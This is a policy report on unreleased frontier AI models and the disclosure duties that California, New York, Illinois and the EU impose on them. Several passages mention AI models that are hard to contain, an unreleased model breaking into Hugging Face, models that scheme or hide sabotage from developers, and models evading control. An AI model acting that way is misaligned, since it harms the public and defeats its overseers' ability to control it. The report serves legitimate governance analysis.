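# Mandatory Disclosure of Unreleased AI Models and the Balance of Power

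## What is a hidden frontier, and what must others know to balance it?

The hidden frontier consists of the most capable AI models that people outside the developing company cannot use and may not know about. AI companies routinely finish a model, use it for their own research and programming, and offer it to customers months later or not at all. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require companies to report some information about such models to public authorities. Supporters of reporting worry about accidents and misuse. Some also worry about power, because a company, or a few people inside it, could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else before anyone else noticed.

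### Development, internal deployment and release

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) separates stages that people often lump together when they talk about "launching" a model. During development, a company is still building the system, which does no real work yet. Internal deployment begins when the system performs useful tasks, but only within the organisation that built it. Release, which Kwon and Casper call external deployment and the US state laws call "deploying", makes the model available to customers or the public. The stages can overlap, since a company keeps using a released model in-house, and its engineers may keep retraining an internal model while their colleagues work with it.

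The hidden frontier includes only unreleased general-purpose models at the leading edge. Much other internally deployed software doesn't affect anyone's power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives TestGen-LLM, a tool Meta used only inside Instagram and Facebook, as an example of internal deployment, but it isn't part of the hidden frontier. Outsiders may know that a frontier model exists but be unable to use it, or they may not know it exists. Evidence of completely secret models is scarce, so the best-documented cases are models whose makers advertised the results.

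Three such cases date from late 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release*. In November, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, produced with an unreleased "research" version of Claude, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. In early December, OpenAI posted six papers that included a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, also from an unreleased internal model, as the Taiwanese journalist 范 (2026) reported in *AI稱推翻四維龐加萊猜想 6篇待審*.

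The size of the gap is harder to establish. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton made a rough estimate using a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Brinton compared Anthropic's internal models with its public ones day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average gap of about 5 points on the chart's capability index. The estimate covers only one company, and it counts each internal model from the day most employees could use it. The real gap may have been larger, since a small team could have been using a model before then.

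### Why companies hold models back

Some of the delay between building a model and releasing it is ordinary preparation. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and spent more than a year with its Voice Engine system, partly on safety research, before showing it to the public. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

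By late 2026, safety had become a possible reason never to release a model. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest models could safely be released to the public, because researchers had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a company that cannot trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it with building the next model, since hidden sabotage would carry over into a more capable successor.

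Releasing a model also takes money and attention. According to Patel, a company must build filters against misuse, design the product, secure its cloud partners' systems, handle lawyers and publicity, and train the model in skills that customers want but its own researchers do not need, such as slide design. Engineers assigned to this work are taken off the next model. Public anger about lost jobs could also make release politically harder.

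The last motive is competitive. If a company sells access to a strong model, its competitors can use it too, whereas keeping the model in-house lets the company automate its scarcest labour, AI researchers. Stix and colleagues think this could eventually be worth more than the sales. They point to Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a superintelligent system, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then in-house.

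Patel predicts from these incentives that the gap will widen, but other pressures could narrow it. Companies still earn their revenue from released models, and employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profit before safety.

### How the internal version differs

A public chatbot and an internal research assistant may share the same underlying model but pose different risks. According to Kwon and Casper, the public version has refusal training, content filters and usage limits, and customers reach it through an interface that logs what they do. Inside the company, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. The model may read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems.

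Who can use an unreleased model matters as much to the balance of power. Stix and colleagues distinguish access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a handful of people such as the chief executive and the board. Limiting access to a few people lowers the chance of careless misuse, but it also means fewer people see how the model is used. If those few alone control the system prompt, they could instruct the model to serve their private interests without the rest of the staff noticing.

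Much of this picture is inference. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their account speculative and said that no public evidence showed what internal systems could reach. Kwon and Casper write more firmly and cite executives' remarks, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that Claude plays a "very active role" in designing its successor. Neither team had access to a company's actual permissions.

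### The argument from balance, and the objection to it

One hopeful view of advanced AI depends on there being many systems with many owners. Sam Altman described it to the journalist Steven Levy in December 2015, when he and Elon Musk announced OpenAI. Altman said that most people are decent and together restrain the few who are not, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

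Owners of AI models can balance one another's power much as states do. If one company used its model to break into other people's computers, owners of comparable models could use them to search their own systems for the same weaknesses, spot the intrusion and repair the damage. A company that expected this response would have less to gain from trying. Nobody has to trust any particular owner, so long as the owners do not all want the same thing and none is too far ahead.

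That last condition is the weakest part of the argument. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, observes that anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt by refusing. Advanced AI could do the work of those people. The paper therefore counts exclusive access, where a few people control AI capabilities that nobody else can match, as one of the main risk factors.

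Secrecy makes this worse, because others cannot balance a model they do not know exists. Stix and colleagues describe how a company might develop such a model. It assigns its best model to AI research, and that model helps to produce a better one, which then takes over the research. If the gains come from improved software, the company does not need much more hardware. Outsiders who watch for new data centres and large chip orders would then see nothing unusual, while a small group inside the company gained abilities in hacking, persuasion or military planning that only states had possessed until then.

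Kwon and Casper give a general reason why outsiders would miss a hidden frontier. Outsiders can learn about a released model without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. They have none of these sources for an internal model, so they depend on what the company decides to tell them.

The objection's strength depends a good deal on the software premise. If large gains still require large new computing facilities, power contracts and construction sites will give at least some warning. The secrecy is also incomplete today. Insiders talk to reporters, companies publish proofs, and an incident can expose a model, as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But leaks depend on somebody's conscience and companies choose which results to publish, so neither gives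 other people a dependable view of what exists.

Stix and colleagues worry about a model that "schemes", meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Balancing among owners does not cover this case at all. The developers themselves would be unaware of the scheming, so they could not report it.

### Four preconditions for balancing

Suppose an AI company has an unreleased model that can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs an electricity grid. Four things must be true before the grid's operator, or anyone acting on its behalf, can offset the company's advantage.

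The operator needs to be aware that the model can find flaws in industrial software, since otherwise the operator has no reason to check its own software. Knowing only the model's name and completion date would not be enough. Even the company may be slow to learn of this ability. Stix and colleagues suspect that companies discover many of their internal models' abilities, including harmful ones, by using the models.

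Next comes time. If engineers need six weeks to repair and test the grid's software, a warning on the day of an attack is worth very little. Stix and colleagues give a small calculation that shows how AI-driven research could shrink the interval. Let *E* stand for algorithmic efficiency, that is, how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing. With growth by a factor *k* each year, efficiency after *t* years is

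*E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ*

They take *k* = 3 as the ordinary pace and assume that an internal model raises it to 9. The company then makes an ordinary year's improvement when 9ᵗ = 3, which gives *t* = ½, or six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, though in calendar terms it doubles the speed. By the same formula, the company's lead over a rival still moving at the old pace grows as 9ᵗ/3ᵗ = 3ᵗ, so two companies that start level would be a factor of 3 apart after one year and a factor of 9 apart after two. The numbers are hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out hardware and any point at which research gets harder. It still shows why a fixed reporting delay could come to matter more, since, as Patel also notes, the same number of months would hide a larger difference in ability.

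The third requirement is comparable capability. The grid operator may know all about the threat and have months to prepare, yet still lack a tool that can find the flaws the company's model finds. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match earlier scores by proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Three months is a short lag by the standards of most industries, but such comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so the lag behind the hidden frontier is longer by an unknown amount.

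Mathematics offers a mild preview of what that unknown amount can mean. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every resulting paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Mathematicians outside the company knew about the model because OpenAI had told them, and they could read the papers, but they could not run the model on their own problems. In September, an advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study had warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies would get ahead of the rest of the field, and had asked the companies to stop testing hard problems on private models.

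Finally, others need the means to act. The grid operator must have the staff to make repairs and the authority to take equipment offline while they work. An official who learns that a company is misusing its model needs the legal power to stop it quickly. Stix and colleagues doubt that the traditional counterweights to corporate power would keep up, because regulators investigate at human speed and workers lose the threat of a strike once AI systems do most of a company's work.

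A report can make others aware of an unreleased model and, if it comes early enough, give them time to respond. By itself it doesn't give them a better model or the authority to intervene, though it may persuade a government to provide either.

### Making companies report, and to whom

The proposed remedy nonetheless starts with requiring companies to report on models before release, or even before internal deployment. Other industries have long accepted similar requirements. Kwon and Casper point out that in the United States, government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit trial protocols before they test a medicine on people. Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency" for AI. Before using a highly advanced model internally, a company would write a system card describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and share it with cleared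 staff and selected government agencies.

Patel and Brinton would instead tie a company's internal use of a model to its release. Amodei had suggested a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that wait, and Brinton would allow only publicly released models in a company's own research. Release would give outsiders some of the capability as well as the knowledge they would get from a report. It would also give that capability to people who might abuse it, and Patel's safeguards would have to contain that danger.

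The usefulness of company reports depends largely on who receives them. A regulator can receive trade secrets in confidence and, where the law allows, demand changes or impose penalties. But it is unlikely to have a model about as strong as the company's, or enough specialists to judge every claim the company makes.

Other governments have intelligence services, armed forces and sometimes domestic AI companies, so they may have both the capability and the means to act. A country with no frontier company of its own might get no warning except a notice from abroad. Sending reports to only one government is also risky. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of state among the people who might use AI to seize power, and a report that reached only such a leader would do little to help anyone else.

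Outside evaluators such as METR could test the model and tell others whether the company's description is accurate. They can't order the company to do anything, and they need its permission or a legal right to access the model. Rival companies come closest to matching the company's capability and could probably make the quickest technical use of a warning, for instance by using their own models to look for the same software flaws. They are also the recipients a company most wants to keep its methods from.

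The public includes the grid operator, independent researchers, journalists and voters. Most of these people cannot test a frontier model or stop its use, but they can repair their own systems and press a government to act. A public notice would reach them without anyone having to decide in advance who needs to know. It would also reach thieves and hostile states, so a company might announce that a model exists and describe its general abilities, but give the technical details only to a regulator or an evaluator.

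## What must companies tell California, New York and Illinois about unreleased models?

California was the first US state to make AI companies report on models they had not released. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that reuse much of its wording, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require companies to publish certain documents and send others to the state, but none requires a company to get permission before it builds a model or uses one internally.

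### Whom SB 53 binds, and about which risks

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes fine-tuning and any other later training by the company. The law does not cover models that need less computing, however capable they are. If the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has heavier duties. Counting affiliates stops a rich parent company from avoiding those duties by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

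These definitions don't depend on whether a model is released, so a company that trained a frontier model but never gave customers access to it would have the same legal status as one that sold it.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Because the definition includes development, storage and use, it covers models that stay in-house. The incident must also take one of these forms:

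- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list fits accidents and terrorism better than it fits an abuse of power by the company itself. If executives used an internal model to break into electricity companies' computers and closely directed the attack, people would be overseeing the model and it would be following its developer's instructions. The attack would therefore seem to fall outside the definition even if the damage passed $1 billion, though lawyers could argue about how much oversight counts as "meaningful". A company that assesses its models strictly by the statute need not ask whether a model would give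 it, or a few people inside it, an advantage nobody else could resist. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity.

### The public framework

Every large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code lists ten subjects the framework must address, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. Paragraph (10) requires the company to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. Under paragraph (7), the company must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders.

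Paragraph (4) comes closest to a check before internal deployment. It covers how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The Legislature did not define "extensively". The company does the review itself and doesn't have to tell anyone that the review took place or what the result was.

A framework describes procedures and does not have to mention any particular model. For example, a company might write that a safety committee examines the results of sabotage tests before a model may edit the company's research code. Readers would know how the company makes such decisions, but not whether a model was already editing the code or how capable it was.

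The state does not judge whether the procedures are good enough. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no standards for what companies disclose. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own published rules can face a civil penalty, which gives the framework some force but also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

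The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Outsiders can compare versions. For example, a new passage about AI systems that run their own experiments might be a sign that the company has begun using them. The company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

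### Why the public report waits for release

Section 22757.12(c) requires a separate document, the transparency report, for information about individual models. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

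The report is due "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The California Legislature defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own employees are presumably not third parties, so it can let its whole research staff use a model without publishing anything about it. The definition also excludes access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, so giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR does not count as deployment.

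The definition seems to cover small launches. Because it refers to "a third party", selling access to a single business would probably require a public transparency report. Publishing only a model's work would not require one. For example, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model in October 2026 without giving readers access to the model, so the manuscripts alone would not have required a report.

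Even when a company does release a model, it need not publish the transparency report until the day of release. If a company used a model internally from March and began selling it in December, the public would be entitled to the report only in December. If the company dropped its plans to sell the model, it would never have to publish a transparency report.

### The confidential internal-use summary

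Only the state receives regular reports on the period before release. Under section 22757.12(d), a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. It must send these summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing.

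This duty covers models that a company never intends to release, which makes it the most important part of SB 53 for unreleased frontier models. But it depends on assessments the company has made, and subdivision (d) does not itself require any. That requirement comes indirectly, because the company must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use and then follow that framework. If the framework calls for an assessment only above some capability threshold, the company may have nothing to summarise for a model below it.

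The Legislature also didn't list what the summary must contain. A company that releases a model must tell the public which languages the model supports. For a model in internal use, the statute doesn't expressly require the company to tell the state the model's name, when work with it began, what it can do or who has access to it. A company might satisfy the wording with a detailed account of each model, or with a page stating that it had examined the risks of internal use and found them low.

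Companies send summaries on a schedule, and starting to use a new model does not trigger one. If a company sends a summary on 1 April and starts using a much stronger model on 2 April, a three-month schedule means the state might not hear about the new model's risks until the start of July. If that model speeds up the company's research, the company could already be training a better one by the time an official reads about the first.

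The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, which journalists and citizens use to request government documents. The statute lets officials share incident reports with other parts of government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The summaries are therefore of no direct use to a grid operator who wants to know whether some company has a model that can find flaws in industrial software. A summary could make a few state employees aware of such a model, but only if the company had assessed the risk and described it clearly.

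### Incident reports

Incident reports, required under section 22757.13, are the remaining source of information about unreleased models. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a critical safety incident involving one of their frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

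The incident report must give the date, a short description and why the event qualifies. It must also state whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model", which lets the state distinguish a customer's misuse of a released product from something that went wrong inside the company. A report about an incident involving a secret model could be the state's first definite sign that the model exists.

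An incident report would come late, because it follows the event, and companies only have to report events that meet a narrow definition. Members of the public may also report incidents, but they seldom see what happens inside an AI company. Employees do, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report serious dangers.

SB 53 adds to companies' other legal duties. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over conduct that included developing and testing models. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly doing this work without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A state can sue over what a company does before release, but only once it has learned enough to make a case.

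### How the assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given the public more information. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire outside auditors and, before training a frontier model, to adopt safety protocols that included a way to shut it down. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

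He then asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. In their June 2025 report, they supported scrutiny of what companies do internally. They argued, in a passage the Assembly committee quoted, that capable AI systems may learn to deceive the people overseeing them, so internal testing and safety controls need as much oversight as a model's external outputs. They added that rules for internal deployment are common in other high-risk technologies. They also cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

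Amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the bill. They were meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. The amendments raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. They also removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Companies would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

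The committee first listed this change among the concessions that narrowed the bill. Later in its analysis, it presented the summaries as a valuable addition, because transparency reports cover only released models and "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". Both descriptions are fair, because the final law gives the state information that transparency reports would not, but the people who might need to defend themselves can't read it.

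In the closing section of the Act, the California Legislature justified confidentiality on the grounds that incident reports, employees' reports and assessments of internal use may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold an assessment that explains how to misuse a model or get past its safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a company has begun using a model with unusual hacking ability. The Legislature made the whole summary confidential, though it could have treated the two differently.

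### What New York does differently

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed more from California's law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating amendments for lawmakers to pass later, according to the law firm Wiley. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the Act into line with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. They also set a revenue threshold for the heavier duties, which the earlier text had based on computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

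The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the article that Hochul had signed in December, so section numbers in older commentary may not match the final text, sections 1420 to 1429 of the General Business Law. Section 1421 covers the framework and the transparency report, with the same ten subjects and definition of "deploy" as in California. New York asks for slightly more in the framework, since companies must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The law applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York State. Internal use by a company's New York staff would probably bring a model under the law.

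The confidential internal-use summary, in section 1422(2), goes to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The usual interval is again three months. A company may request a different reasonable schedule, but the office has to agree to it, whereas in California the company specifies its own.

New York also requires companies to report incidents sooner. Under section 1422(3), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. It cannot wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

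Section 1428 has no counterpart in SB 53. It bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the new office's costs. Because the rule covers development, a company with no released model would still have to file. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, major owners and contact people, and the company must renew it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed. This may show the public that a little-known company is working at the frontier, but the section does not require the company to list its models.

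The office could ask for more. Section 1428 lets it decide what other information the statement must contain. Under section 1429, it may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency in keeping with the Act's purpose. The Act's examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. Requiring notice whenever a company starts using a new frontier model internally would go further than those examples, though the wording seems broad enough to allow it. A company might argue in court that the legislature chose periodic summaries instead.

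California gave its officials less power to make rules than New York did. The September 2025 amendments removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the Legislature has to enact them. Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls some of New York's provisions a "marked departure" from California's law. For unreleased models, New York's power to make new rules may prove the most important difference, but only if the office uses it.

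### What Illinois adds

Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates the signing to 6 July, and Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* to 7 July. Both describe the law as closely modelled on California's and New York's. Its main new requirement is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028.

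Section 10(a) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't require companies to publish a framework until 1 January 2028. Section 10(e), which covers confidential internal-use summaries, has no such delay, so it should apply from the start of 2027. For a year, Illinois will receive summaries of assessments without requiring the framework that explains how companies carry out those assessments. This may matter little in practice, because the same companies already have to publish frameworks in California.

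Companies send the summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. As in New York, the state has a say in any schedule other than every three months. Companies must report incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The agency's reporting system must include a question about whether internal use was involved, but the list of what a developer's report "shall include" mentions only the date, the reasons and a short description. The agency can probably require an answer by making the question compulsory on its form.

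The Illinois General Assembly also excluded slightly more from the definition of "deploy". The term doesn't cover giving a third party access mainly for "researching" a frontier model, as well as for developing or evaluating it. A company could let university scientists study an unreleased model without having to publish a transparency report in Illinois. More people would then know about the model, but only those the company chose.

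From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement much like New York's, but they must renew it every year. It also lists owners and offices, and does not have to list models.

### The duties compared

| Duty | Who receives the information | Deadline | Does it cover a model never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public | In force in California; from 1 January 2027 in New York and 1 January 2028 in Illinois; yearly review, with 30 days to publish material changes | Yes, through general procedures; the company need not name the model |
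| Transparency report | The public | Before or at release | No |
| Internal-use summary | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months or another reasonable schedule, which needs the state's agreement in New York and Illinois | Yes, if the company has assessed catastrophic risk from internal use |
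| Critical safety incident report | The same state offices, plus the attorney general in Illinois | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Yes, if the event meets the definition |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours in all three states | Yes, if the event meets the definition |
| Disclosure statement | State office in New York and Illinois; no such duty in California | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model; renewal every two years in New York and every year in Illinois | It covers the company, but need not list its models |

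### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could pass a law that pre-empts many of these state rules, meaning they would no longer apply where the federal law displaces them. SB 53 acknowledges this in its text. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. If a company built a secret model for the federal government under a contract that forbade it to tell anyone else, California might receive no information about that model.

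On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

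That phrase could especially weaken the rules for unreleased models. A company could argue that using a model to write code and run experiments for its successor is part of developing AI, so a state that requires reports on such use is targeting development. A requirement to file a report when a product goes on sale is easier to defend as a rule about products. The states might then lose power over unreleased models, which the public cannot examine, while keeping some power over released ones. How much they lost would depend on the bill's definitions and on whether the federal disclosures covered internal use.

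Senators were working on a different plan in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. The power to block a model is much stronger than anything in the three state laws. But if it applied only to releases, a company could still use a blocked model internally, and without state reporting, fewer officials might know about it.

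By early December 2026 neither plan had become law. California's rules remained in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to start within weeks.

All three states also let officials accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of their own, but they differ in how much a company could then skip. In California and New York, the substitution applies only to incident reporting, so companies would still have to send internal-use summaries. New York would also require companies to send it copies of the federal incident reports at the same time as they send them to the federal authorities. Illinois's provision refers to compliance with the whole Act. The federal rule would have to include equivalent incident reports and audits, and address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Act, but the conditions do not mention internal-use summaries. Unless the agency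 treated the summaries as part of that equivalence, a company following the federal rule might no longer have to send them to Illinois.

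## What does the European Union require before a model is placed on the market?

The European Union's AI Act can require a company to tell a public authority about a powerful model before the company has finished training it. None of the three US state laws does that. But the Act's rules for such models depend on "placing on the market", a phrase from European product-safety law, and lawyers disagree about whether a company that uses a model only in-house has placed it on the market.

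### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act applies to any "provider", meaning a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

Providers have extra duties if their model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure those capabilities before the model exists, the Act also presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations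 and sold it in Europe would have these extra duties, though none of the three state laws would cover it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less computing, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should count nearly all the computing that contributes to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning and producing private synthetic training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computing for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose knowledge it transfers to a smaller one. The guidelines allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

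### Notice before training ends

Article 52(1) is the provision most likely to reveal an unreleased model. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or once "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it meets the condition.

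The duty to notify the European Commission can arise before training ends, and even before it starts. According to the guidelines, a company can estimate a model's computing in advance because large training runs take months of planning and the chips have to be set aside beforehand. The Commission therefore expects companies to estimate a model's total computing before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the two weeks for notifying the Commission start then. If it falls below, the company must keep tracking its actual and expected computing use, and notify the Commission when it sees that the model will cross the threshold.

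Suppose a large frontier developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough for the state laws to cover it as well. It trains the model from April to July, uses it internally through the autumn and starts selling it in December. Its EU notice would be due by 15 March, about nine months before customers could use the model. California would normally hear about it only after internal use began, and only if the company had assessed the risks of that use.

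Under the guidelines, the notice needs to contain only the estimated amount of computing, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company arrived at it. It doesn't need to cover what the company expects the model to do, who will use it or when it will go on sale.

A company that wants an exemption has to tell the Commission more. It can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, despite the amount of computing used to train it, but must support the claim with what it knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, training methods and expected use of tools. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, and the company's duties continue while the Commission decides. As a result, the fullest early descriptions the Commission receives may be of models that their makers say are not among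 the most advanced.

Under Article 52(6), the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. In principle, the public could learn about a model from this list before its release. But the article sets no deadline for adding a model, and the Commission must protect trade secrets. A company might claim that the model's existence is a trade secret.

The guidelines also limit how often a company has to give notice. The Commission treats everything a company builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, including later versions. If a company had already given notice of a model and then trained it to be far better at hacking, it would probably not have to send a second notice. The rule also helps regulators, because a company's duties for a model on the market would still cover an unreleased version of it.

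A company's intentions also matter. The Commission's guidance on models already in training in August 2025 referred to models that companies were training "with a view to placing" them on the market. A company that builds a model solely for its own researchers could argue that it has nothing to notify.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific measures. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in another way. The European Commission warns that companies that have not signed the Code may receive more requests for information and model access.

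Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which in the Commission's view begins with the large pre-training run, so a company can't wait until it is ready to sell the model. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must also evaluate the model when it passes set points in the computing used to train it, the computing it uses to produce answers, or its "affordances" (its tools and permissions). Giving an internal model the ability to start its own training runs could be such a point.

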